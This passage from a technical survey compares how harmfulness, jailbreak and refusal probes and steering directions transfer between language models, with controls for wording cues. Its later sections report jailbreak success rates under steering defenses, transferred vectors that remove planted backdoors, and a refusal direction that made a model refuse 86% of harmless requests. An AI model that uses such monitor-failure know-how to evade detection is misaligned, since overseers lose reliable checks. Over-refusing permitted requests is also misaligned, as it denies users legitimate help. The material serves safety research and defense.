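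For jailbreaking, word counts performed best on both tests. Removing every prompt that contained any of the 50 most predictive words left no jailbreak prompts, so this dataset can't show whether a probe detects anything beyond characteristic wording. A high transferred AUROC for jailbreaking is therefore weak evidence that two models share a concept of it.

### Concepts left out of the bank

Lee and Kondor then built a bank of eight probes, for six kinds of harm plus toxicity and sentiment, and tried to transfer three concepts that were not in it.

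| Held-out concept | ISF | Qwen2.5-3B, quotient | Qwen2.5-3B, full space | Mistral-7B, quotient | Mistral-7B, full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.681 | 0.952 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.020 | 0.760 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Overall harmfulness | 0.124 | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

They conclude that full-space transfer can hide a lack of coverage. That is true in the sense that a tester can't tell from the full-space map that the bank doesn't cover privacy. But the AUROC of 0.952 was measured on labelled examples run through the target model, so the transferred privacy probe did work there, even though the quotient shows that it relies on directions outside the bank.

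Coverage also depends on which probes the tester puts in the bank. Computing the ISF for privacy requires a source probe for privacy, and the tester could add that probe to the bank. Without any change to either model, the ISF would rise from 0.014 to 1 and the quotient's AUROC from 0.681 to 0.952, because the two methods agree on every probe in the bank.

The same problem affects Lee and Kondor's silent-failure rate. A concept counts as a silent failure if its ISF is below 0.05 but its probe reaches an AUROC of at least 0.75 through the full-space map on all three targets. They evaluated 21 concepts with banks of three sizes.

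| Bank | Silent failures | Rate | AUROC lost by using the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 probes | 5 of 21 | 23.8% | 0.011–0.027 |
| Ten probes, without sentiment | 6 of 21 | 28.6% | 0.013–0.030 |
| Five main probes | 8 of 21 | 38.1% | 0.043–0.066 |

The last column covers only concepts that pass the 0.05 threshold. The rates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.8% to 42.9% for the full bank. More importantly, every monitor counted as a failure performed acceptably on all three targets, so a developer who followed the rule would discard five working monitors out of 21. That caution may be reasonable when nobody can check the target, but only if a low ISF also identifies monitors that don't work.

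Full coverage did not guarantee transfer. The clearest failure in the safety test was the jailbreaking probe, which reached only 0.669 on Mistral even though it was in the bank and so had an ISF of about 1.

Leaving a concept out of the texts used to fit the map is a different test from leaving its probe out of the bank. When Lee and Kondor fitted the map to Qwen2.5-3B only on film reviews, sentiment transferred at 0.966, but toxicity reached only 0.596 and jailbreaking 0.523. When they used conversations from Toxic-chat instead, toxicity reached 0.902, jailbreaking 0.941 and sentiment 0.871. A full-space map therefore transfers what varied in its fitting texts rather than everything. The fitting texts for the main experiments came from all the concept datasets combined.

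### How far to trust the in-span fraction

Across 18 concepts, the correlation between ISF and the AUROC through the quotient was between 0.74 and 0.80, depending on the target. However, 11 of those concepts were in the bank and had an ISF of about 1, while the other seven were not in the bank. The correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups, so it may be weaker support for using ISF as a warning sign than its size suggests.

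A better test removes one probe at a time and measures how well its concept transfers through the remaining probes. Lee and Kondor did this with a bank of 13 probes. ISF ranged from 0.003 for sentiment to 0.288 for discrimination, and its correlation with AUROC across the 13 concepts was only 0.01 to 0.08. On Qwen2.5-3B, for example, privacy had a higher ISF than jailbreaking (0.206 versus 0.161) but a much lower AUROC (0.455 versus 0.929).

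Correlated concepts explain part of this. Jailbreak prompts often ask for harmful or toxic material, so probes for toxicity and harmfulness can detect many of them even if the probes' weights point in quite different directions. ISF compares weight vectors, but detection depends on how the scores vary across texts.

ISF also depends on the choice of coordinates, even though the theory treats that choice as arbitrary. Take a bank with the single probe (1, 0) and a new probe (1, 1), which has an ISF of 0.5. If we triple the second coordinate of every activation, the new probe must become (1, 1/3) to give the same scores, and its ISF rises to 0.9. A threshold such as 0.05 therefore has no fixed meaning across models or layers. The tester could instead measure how much of the variance in the new probe's scores the bank's scores explain on unlabelled text, since rescaling the coordinates doesn't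 change that share.

### Using the quotient to locate the shared signal

The quotient can help show what a successful transfer depends on, although it can't prove that a transfer is real. The next table compares the two methods on Mistral when one probe at a time is removed from the 11-probe bank.

| Removed concept | ISF | AUROC through the other ten probes' directions | AUROC through the full-space map |
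|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.019 | 0.757 | 0.820 |
| Toxicity | 0.181 | 0.636 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.170 | 0.922 | 0.669 |

The directions of the ten safety probes don't help sentiment transfer, so the map must have carried something else that tracks sentiment. Much of toxicity's transfer also depends on directions the other probes don't have.

Jailbreaking shows the reverse pattern. The part of its probe that overlaps with the other probes works far better on Mistral than the whole probe does. Mistral's activations therefore contain enough information to detect these prompts, and the part specific to jailbreaking lowers the probe's performance. The signal that transferred was probably a more general one for harmful or toxic content.

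The same comparison could test whether a harmfulness probe contains anything specific to safety. The tester would build a bank from concepts unrelated to safety, such as topic, sentiment, politeness and length, and split the harmfulness probe into the part inside the bank's span and the part outside it. If the inside part alone transferred as well as the whole probe, general similarity could explain the result. If most of the transfer came from the outside part, that would be better evidence for a shared safety concept, provided that this part also transferred better than an equally large part of a probe for an unrelated concept.

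## Ruling out cues in the words of the prompt

If the harmful prompts in the training data often contain "bomb" or "kill", a probe can learn to detect those words. It may then transfer to any other model that receives the same prompts and whose activations encode which words they contain, even if neither model represents harm.

### Harmfulness probes on an untrained network

In two versions of a report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions across 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. The harmful prompts came from seven categories of BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At each stage they computed the difference-of-means direction and tested it on new prompts from the same sources. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model had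 learned anything about language.

Maruyama and Pace suspect that a few telltale tokens separate the two groups. The mathematics shows how this could work in an untrained network, which gives each token w its own random vector e_w. Suppose a prompt's activation is simply the average of its token vectors. Let f_w(x) be the share of prompt x that consists of token w, and let Δ_w be how much larger that share is in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, on average. The harmfulness direction is then the sum of Δ_w e_w over all tokens. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a new prompt's score is roughly proportional to

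Σ_w Δ_w f_w(x)

This is a word-count classifier, even though it takes activations as input.

To test the explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. In some categories the early AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed close to 1. In their earlier version, they suggested that models may capture these two categories more easily. In the later version, they note that an untrained network cannot have learned them, so some other cue probably survived the rewriting.

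Another test used prompts from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". When the directions were used to separate the original requests from these cleaned ones, the untrained network's AUROC was between 0.5 and 0.7, and it rose with training. Alarming words still appeared only in the harmful versions, so if they had produced the original AUROC of 0.9, they should have helped here too, unless the new prompts use different alarming words from BeaverTails. Much of the early signal may therefore have come from phrasing. Consistent with this, early scores rose again when the harmless versions were phrased differently from the harmful ones.

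A direction can transfer between versions of a model even when the first version has learned nothing about harm. Maruyama and Pace applied the direction computed from the random starting weights, unchanged, to later versions of the model. It did badly on the early ones but reached a high AUROC on the late ones, which may have learned something about harm.

### Classifiers that use only the text

The obvious control is a word-count classifier like the one Lee and Kondor compared with their transferred probes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only to the extent that the probe outperforms such a classifier.

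Many harmfulness probes are only slightly more accurate than a classifier that uses just the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained probes on pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, and the probes had above 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes, a simple method, mostly scored above 95% using only counts of words and short phrases.

On XSTest, where alarming words don't reveal the label, Tsatsos's probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text classifier scored 0.73. That classifier counted sequences of three to five characters. Tsatsos then applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probe's advantage for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03.

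Even so, the Llama probe transferred without loss to the two models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC on OR-Bench rose by 0.04 on one and 0.02 on the other. A probe can evidently keep all of its performance on another model while detecting little more than a text classifier does, so testing whether it does can't replace this control.

The text classifier needs as many labels as the probe had. Lee and Kondor's word-count classifier for toxicity scored 0.67 with 25 labels and 0.90 with all of them, so comparing the transferred probe with the 25-label version would have made the probe look far more impressive. A probe that beats a well-trained word-count classifier could still be relying on other cues, such as grammar, tone or topic.

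### What random labels test

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model or from the probe's ability to memorize. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing each word's label.

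| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to use linear probes in transfer tests.

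*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks of this kind don't resemble language. In such a task, "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, whereas in real sentences it can be either. Harm also depends on context, since "kill" occurs in both harmful and harmless requests.

A simpler version shuffles the labels of whole prompts, but this does not detect reliance on telltale words. When Maruyama and Pace shuffled their training labels 20 times, the average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, as expected. With the true labels, however, an untrained network had scored about 0.9. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the words as well as to harm, so a probe that detects only words still passes. Individual shuffles also gave high or low scores by chance, especially late in training, so a single shuffle isn't enough.

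The control works better if it preserves the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will succeed from its hidden state partway through its reasoning. Such a probe could do well by detecting the position and learning how often the model succeeds from there. The paper's control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. For harmful requests, assigning the labels within each matched pair by coin flip serves the same purpose, as in the stricter baseline for the one-task similarity score.

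### Matched prompts and new datasets

A tester can also remove the cues from the test prompts. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) computed harmfulness directions for five models from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, a safety benchmark, and 100 instructions from Alpaca. The main test used 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyze it during an authorized investigation use many of the same words. Schwarz also trained word-based classifiers on the 200 AdvBench and Alpaca prompts.

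| Test prompts | Probes | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (Tsatsos) | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| OR-Bench (Tsatsos) | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |
| AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts (Schwarz) | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| 70 matched pairs (Schwarz) | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.57 |

On the matched pairs, the word-based classifiers dropped almost to chance. The probes lost much of their performance but still scored the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so they detected something that those classifiers had not learned from the same prompts.

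Matched requests still differ in wording, since something in the text has to make one of them harmful. Text classifiers that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs reached 0.87 to 0.96 on held-out pairs. The control works because the probe was trained on other prompts, where the harmful requests also differed from the harmless ones in topic and style. A probe trained on matched pairs should be compared with a text classifier trained on the same pairs.

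Testing probes on new datasets is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, then tested them on other datasets. The probes caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. These figures depend on a threshold set on the training data, so they could be low even if the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. When asked directly, three of the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in the same two datasets, so the probes had not learned to use these models' ability to recognize harm.

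Changing the dataset can also introduce a new cue. Schwarz's probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. One possible reason is that probes trained on AdvBench, which consists mainly of commands, treated XSTest's prompts as harmless because most of them are questions.

### Neighboring concepts

A probe that passes all these tests may still detect something broader than harm, because chat models refuse harmful requests and also decline questions they cannot answer. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts to compare these two kinds of refusal. The prompts in a set share a topic and a form, such as a request for somebody's phone number. One prompt is about something fictional or unknowable, another is about something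 real but sensitive, and each of these has a close variant that the model should answer.

In each of six models, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish prompts refused for either safety or ignorance from their answerable variants, then tested it on the other kind of refusal. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the ignorance prompts correctly, while accuracy in the other direction was only 58% to 63%. For Llama-3-8B, probes transferred from safety to ignorance retained about 78% of the above-chance accuracy of probes trained directly on ignorance refusals, compared with about 28% for the reverse transfer. A "safety" probe can thus detect refusals unrelated to safety, and if it works on a second model, that may be because the two models share this broader signal.

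Son and colleagues argue that shared templates do not explain the similarity between the two kinds of refused prompt, because the activations of the refused prompts were less similar to each other than those of the answerable variants were. But the same pattern would appear if templates caused most of the similarity and the reasons for refusal reduced it. Their stronger safeguard was to compute each refusal direction by subtracting the activations of the matched variants, which removes most of what the template contributes. The asymmetry could still arise because the ignorance prompts often name fictional things, and a probe that learned to detect unfamiliar names would fail on safety refusals.

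Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used a wider range of comparisons. In 25 models, they computed a direction for sentences about pain and others for fear, negative emotion, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, excitement, sadness and numbness (injury without felt pain). The cosine between the pain and fear directions averaged only 0.12, but it was this low because the pain direction had been computed by subtracting a group of sentences that included fear. When both directions were measured relative to neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58.

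Comparisons between harmfulness and related concepts need a common baseline, because changing the baseline for one concept can reverse the sign of the cosine. Suppose pain sentences differ from neutral ones by s + p and fear sentences by s + f, where s is what they share and the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the pain and fear directions is 0.5. If the tester instead computes the pain direction by subtracting the fear sentences from the pain sentences, it becomes p − f, and its cosine with the fear direction s + f is −0.5.

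Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether words alone could account for their results. Fixed word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe separated pain sentences from the controls with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, so high separation was weak evidence that the models represented anything beyond the words. A better test kept most of the wording and changed the target, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The score on the pain direction dropped in at least 22 of the 25 models and lost about half of its rise above neutral conversations. A tester could do the same with harm by changing who wants to do what to whom. Tagliabue and colleagues computed a separate direction in each model and did not transfer any between models.

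### Properties of the request and states of the model

Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model receives it, so a good enough text classifier can match any harmfulness probe. Showing that a third language model matches the probe therefore proves little. It is more useful to compare the probe with classifiers too simple to capture the request's meaning.

Whether a model answers correctly or refuses depends on the model as well as the prompt. Two models can receive the same question and only one may get it right, so the text alone cannot determine both labels. If a frozen probe predicts each model's own result, shared wording is a less likely explanation for the probe's success.

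Questions that are hard for both models can still produce such a result, including for the correctness probes that transferred well through distances to anchors. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Probes usually predicted a model's correctness about as well from another model's activations as from its own. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that if a model makes more mistakes about history, a probe can predict them just by recognizing history questions.

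Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. A model's own activations then had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in mathematics.

Questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly also give a sharp test of a transferred probe. If the probe has learned only which questions the source model tends to get wrong, it should score about 0.5 or lower on these questions, because the target's label is always the opposite of the source's. A score clearly above 0.5 would suggest that the probe detects something about the target's own state. For refusals, the tester would use borderline requests that one model answers and the other refuses. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so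 their prompts cannot be used for this test.

Another way to hold difficulty fixed is to sample several answers to one question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in the reasoning, hidden states added little information beyond question difficulty across different questions, but still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Those answers can also differ in length and in the model's confidence, so a baseline should include both.

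### A test for a harmful-request probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B works on Mistral-7B because both models represent harmfulness. The test could run as follows:

1. Train the probe on labelled prompts from several sources, with questions and commands in both classes. Train a word-count classifier on the same prompts and labels.
2. Freeze both. Fit a linear map between the models on unlabelled general text, harmful requests and harmless requests, none of them from the test set.
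3. Write 300 new matched pairs on about 20 topics, and have reviewers check that the two requests in each pair have the same topic, form and length.
4. Score the pairs with the word-count classifier and with the probe on both models. Train a fresh probe on Mistral with the original training prompts, for measurement only.
5. Write matched pairs for neighboring concepts, such as unanswerable against answerable questions and frightening against calm descriptions. Apply the harmfulness probe to them, then carry a separate probe for each concept through the same map.

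The tester should decide how to interpret the results before seeing them.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| On Llama, the probe does no better than word counts | The probe is unsuitable, so the test cannot settle whether harmfulness transfers |
| The probe beats word counts on Llama but not on Mistral | Evidence against transfer of the concept |
| On Mistral, it separates a neighboring concept as well as it separates harm | The shared signal is broader than harm |
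| The neighboring concepts' own probes retain as much performance as the harmfulness probe | Harmfulness transfers, but no better than other concepts |
| The probe beats word counts on both models, separates harm best and retains the most performance | Evidence for concept-specific transfer |

With 300 pairs, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for 70 pairs. Suppose word counts score 0.56, the probe scores 0.82 on Llama, and a fresh probe scores 0.80 on Mistral. If the Llama probe scored 0.74 on Mistral, it would retain 80% of the fresh probe's performance above chance. If probes for neighboring concepts also retained about 80%, that would count against the idea that the two models represent harm in an especially similar way. A transferred score of 0.57, close to the word-count score, would count against transfer of the concept itself, however well the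 same probe did on ordinary test prompts.

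## Testing transfer by changing the target model's behaviour

A transferred probe can work perfectly on a signal that the target model never uses. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later layer takes that number as input. A probe that reads it has an AUROC of 1, yet changing the number has no effect on the answer. A steering test can detect this. The tester transfers a safety direction from the source model to the target, adds it to the target's activations while the target generates answers, and checks whether the answers become safer.

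### Signals that a model encodes but does not act on

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, but Gemma still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. If Gemma used this signal, adding the concept direction for invented things should have made it decline more often, but it declined less often.

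A single direction both detected and controlled a simpler behavior, whether Gemma wraps its JSON output in code-block marks. Adding the direction removed the marks from every answer, and none of 100 random directions of the same length did so. However, Galeone and colleagues built it from the output vectors of the two competing tokens, so it was almost certain to affect which of them came next. A direction computed from average activations was nearly at right angles to it. Most of their experiments used 20 to 55 questions per condition, enough to show that the same direction doesn't always both detect and control a behavior, but too few to show how often this happens.

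Even when a model does use a concept, the best probe may not be the best steering direction. Suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and n is an unrelated feature such as formality. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly c. On average, though, the two groups differ only in the first number, so the concept direction is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises c by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding the probe's weights raises c by 2 but also lowers the formality, n, by 1.

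### Comparing directions at equal side effects

A strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so the tester has to control its size. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, replace each activation h with

h + a ||h|| w

where w has length 1 and a sets the strength. The factor ||h|| matters because activations differ greatly in size. At the layers they used, the typical length was about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

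Steering at the same relative strength can still disturb some models much more than others. At a = 0.1, the side effect in Gemma was about 100 times as large as in the other two models. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. They compared directions at the strengths that produced the same divergence. A random direction at that divergence shows how much of the change in behavior any disturbance of that size would cause.

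Transferred directions can have a high win rate without clearly beating the baseline. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes a study in which Agarwal moved directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The transferred directions had a win rate of 71.0%, but the baseline was 65.7%, and the advantage from transfer was not statistically significant. The 71.0% also came from using the best steering strength for each pair, which a tester could find only by trying several strengths on the target model.

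### Separate rules for probes and directions

A probe w needs a map M from target to source and becomes Mᵀw. A steering direction is a displacement of the activation, so it travels the other way. Let N be a matrix fitted from source to target, so that the target's activation is approximately Nx + d when the source's is x. If x moves by δ, the estimate for the target moves by

N(x + δ) + d − (Nx + d) = Nδ

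The constant d cancels, and the transferred direction is Nδ, rescaled to whatever length the test requires.

The reason for having two rules is clearest when the target is an exact copy of the source in other coordinates, y = Tx. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that what must stay the same is the effect of a displacement on a readout:

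((T⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Tδ) = w · δ

For example, if T triples the second coordinate, the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 1/3) and the direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), so their dot product stays at 2. If the tester used the direction's rule for both, the dot product would be 10.

Probes and steering directions both transfer poorly under the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for directions to carry probes into Gemma, the probes retained between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, compared with 86% to 91% under the correct rule. Gemma's truthfulness direction had 62% of the effect of Llama's own direction when carried into Llama by the correct rule, but it pushed Llama slightly the wrong way when carried by the rule for probes.

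### Results for three language models

Sadeghi and Becker first looked for the best probe and the best steering direction within each model. They tested a family of directions

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the concept direction and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. In the example with formality, this is a multiple of (1 + λ, −1) if n has a variance of 1. A small λ gives nearly the ideal probe (1, −1), and a large λ gives (1, 0), the concept direction itself.

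The concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of a positive word rather than a negative one after "Overall, the experience was". In every model, the best probes had a smaller λ than the best steering directions. Probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the concept direction. But a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the concept direction's steering effect for truthfulness.

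They then fitted ridge maps between the models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, without concept labels, and used the maps to transfer both kinds of object. The table shows how much of the target's own above-chance probing performance and steering effect each transfer retained.

| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
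| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering retained less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of the difference comes from measuring probes by AUROC, which changes slowly near 1. A probe can lose a third of the separation between two classes and still retain about 85% of its AUROC above chance. The probes retained 65% to 79% of their separation, which was more than steering retained in nine of the 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance (at least 80% for strong sharing, below 50% for weak).

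The map may also cause some of the steering loss. It explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the concept texts. Neither concept concerns harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence of how well refusal would transfer.

A third concept, "unknown", is closer to a safety behaviour, because steering toward it should make a model admit that it doesn't know. On wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, each model's own direction raised the share of such admissions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Transferred directions had 30% to 79% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Since a random direction had 30% of that effect in Qwen, little of the effect of the weakest transfers may be specific to the concept.

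Steering can also succeed where a comparison of directions would predict failure. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, yet steering with them produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own direction seems to lie along coordinates unrelated to sentiment.

### Refusal and backdoors through trained mappings

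In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering transfer could make target models refuse harmful prompts and whether it could remove backdoors. A backdoor is a behavior planted during training that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In both tasks, which used models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the transferred vectors changed the target's outputs as intended. Oozeer and colleagues conclude that developers can use smaller models to align larger ones efficiently.

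They also designed a harder task, in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to the backdoor. The intervention has to remove the backdoor without losing the knowledge, so the task tests for side effects as well as safety.

Their mappings are trained, and some are autoencoders, networks that compress an activation and reconstruct it. The models' own weights need not change, but each pair of models needs its own trained mapping. Like the least-squares maps of Huang and colleagues, a flexible mapping fitted on texts that contain the concept may return the target model's own direction for the concept. Successful steering is therefore better evidence of a shared representation when the mapping is simple and was fitted on texts without the concept.

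A developer may still have a practical reason to import a direction from another model, because the target may not represent safety reliably. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) points out that methods which take a steering direction from the target assume that it does. It transfers safety guidance across model families to specialized models, for which that assumption may fail. If it fails, the target's own direction would also be a poor standard for judging the transferred one.

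### From language models to image and video generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, left unsafe prompts out of the fitting altogether. They learned a safety direction in a language model and used it to steer image and video generators, which turn a prompt into activations with a text encoder before drawing anything. The procedure has four steps:

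1. Run 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts through the language model. The two prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, for example a man lying still on a sidewalk and a bloodied corpse lying there. Average each prompt's final-layer activations over its tokens, and average the differences (safe minus unsafe) to get the direction v.
2. Run about 27,000 harmless texts, mostly image captions and Wikipedia text, through the language model and the generator's text encoder. Center the activations and fit a map N from one to the other.
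3. Carry the direction across as Nv and correct its length.
4. Add the result, multiplied by a strength α, to the text encoder's activation for every token of a new prompt.

The correction in step 3 is needed because a map fitted only on harmless texts can stretch or shrink the safety direction arbitrarily. Let β be the median length of the centered harmless activations in the target, divided by the same median in the source. The steering vector is

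β ||v|| · Nv / ||Nv||

If v has length 2 and the target's activations are typically five times as long as the source's, the steering vector has length 10, whatever length the map gave it. The rule corrects the vector's length, but it doesn't recover any part of the direction that the map lost. In a test on the image generator Flux1-Schnell, leaving out this correction weakened the effect.

Poppi and colleagues tried a rotation, a ridge map and a small neural network as the map. They gave each generator 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images and counted an image as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. The table shows the share of unsafe images, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on harmless prompts in brackets. FID measures image quality as the distance between the generated images and a reference set, so lower is better.

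| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.6% (34.5) | 38.4% (31.5) | 30.4% (31.7) |
| Random | 28.1% (31.8) | 29.9% (36.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) |
| Names of the unsafe categories | 14.9% (38.5) | 17.9% (33.0) | 40.7% (31.4) | 28.3% (31.5) |
| Learned in the target | 8.5% (35.3) | 9.6% (43.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 9.1% (42.1) |
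| From Llama-3.1-8B, ridge map | 11.0% (35.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 17.1% (33.9) | 10.5% (42.2) |
| From Llama-3.1-8B, rotation | 3.8% (34.4) | 3.5% (49.1) | 8.7% (43.1) | 0.2% (73.5) |

The direction transferred with the ridge map did almost as well as one learned in the target from unsafe prompts, and image quality was about the same. Directions from Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B came within 7 percentage points of the target's own. The neural network had no clear advantage over the ridge map, so a linear map seems to be enough.

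Steering the video generator Wan2.2 using Llama's direction and a rotation gave an unsafe share of about 75% at α = −3 and 7% at α = 5. This contrast overstates the benefit of steering, because a negative α pushes toward unsafe content. Reversing the sign is still a useful check, because if steering worked only by damaging the output, the unsafe share should fall in both directions.

### Random directions and broken output

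The random directions in the table show why both controls are necessary. A random vector barely changed the share of unsafe images on the two Flux generators, but on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo it removed more than 40% of them, while image quality got clearly worse. An image too distorted to show anything recognizable will probably not trigger the detectors.

The ridge direction passes this check because it gave fewer unsafe images and better quality than the random vector on both of those generators. The rotation's 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo is harder to attribute to safety, since the FID more than doubled. The direction built from the category names is also a useful control because it uses no source model. It halved unsafe images on Flux1-Schnell, so part of the benefit there did not require transfer.

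In text, broken output can also look like a safety failure. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared several steering defenses against jailbreaks on Falcon-Mamba-7B. With one defense, every attack appeared to succeed, but only 9.5% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were coherent. The automatic judge had counted the rest, which were repetitive, as compliance. Kim and Han's scoring can err in the opposite direction by counting an irrelevant answer as a refusal. A tester therefore needs to check coherence separately from safety.

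Random directions don't always make a model look safer, either. On RWKV-6, the refusal direction lowered one attack's success rate from 47.5% to 17.5%, while a random direction of the same size raised it to 82.5%.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A direction that makes a model refuse everything would pass any test that uses only harmful requests. When Bosco and Srinivasan added a refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba's activations on every prompt, the success rate of attacks that dictate the opening words of the answer fell from 98% to 5%. But the model also refused 86% of harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 12%.

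Their defensive gate avoids most of this drawback. A linear probe scores each prompt once, and the program adds the refusal direction to the answer only if the score passes a threshold. Attack success stayed at 5%, and refusals of the harmless requests returned to 12%. They built the same kind of gate for transformers, in which each token draws directly on earlier ones, and for state-space and recurrent models, which carry earlier text forward in a running state.

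| Model | Type | Attack success without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2-7B | Mixed | 31.7% | 0.0–5.0% |

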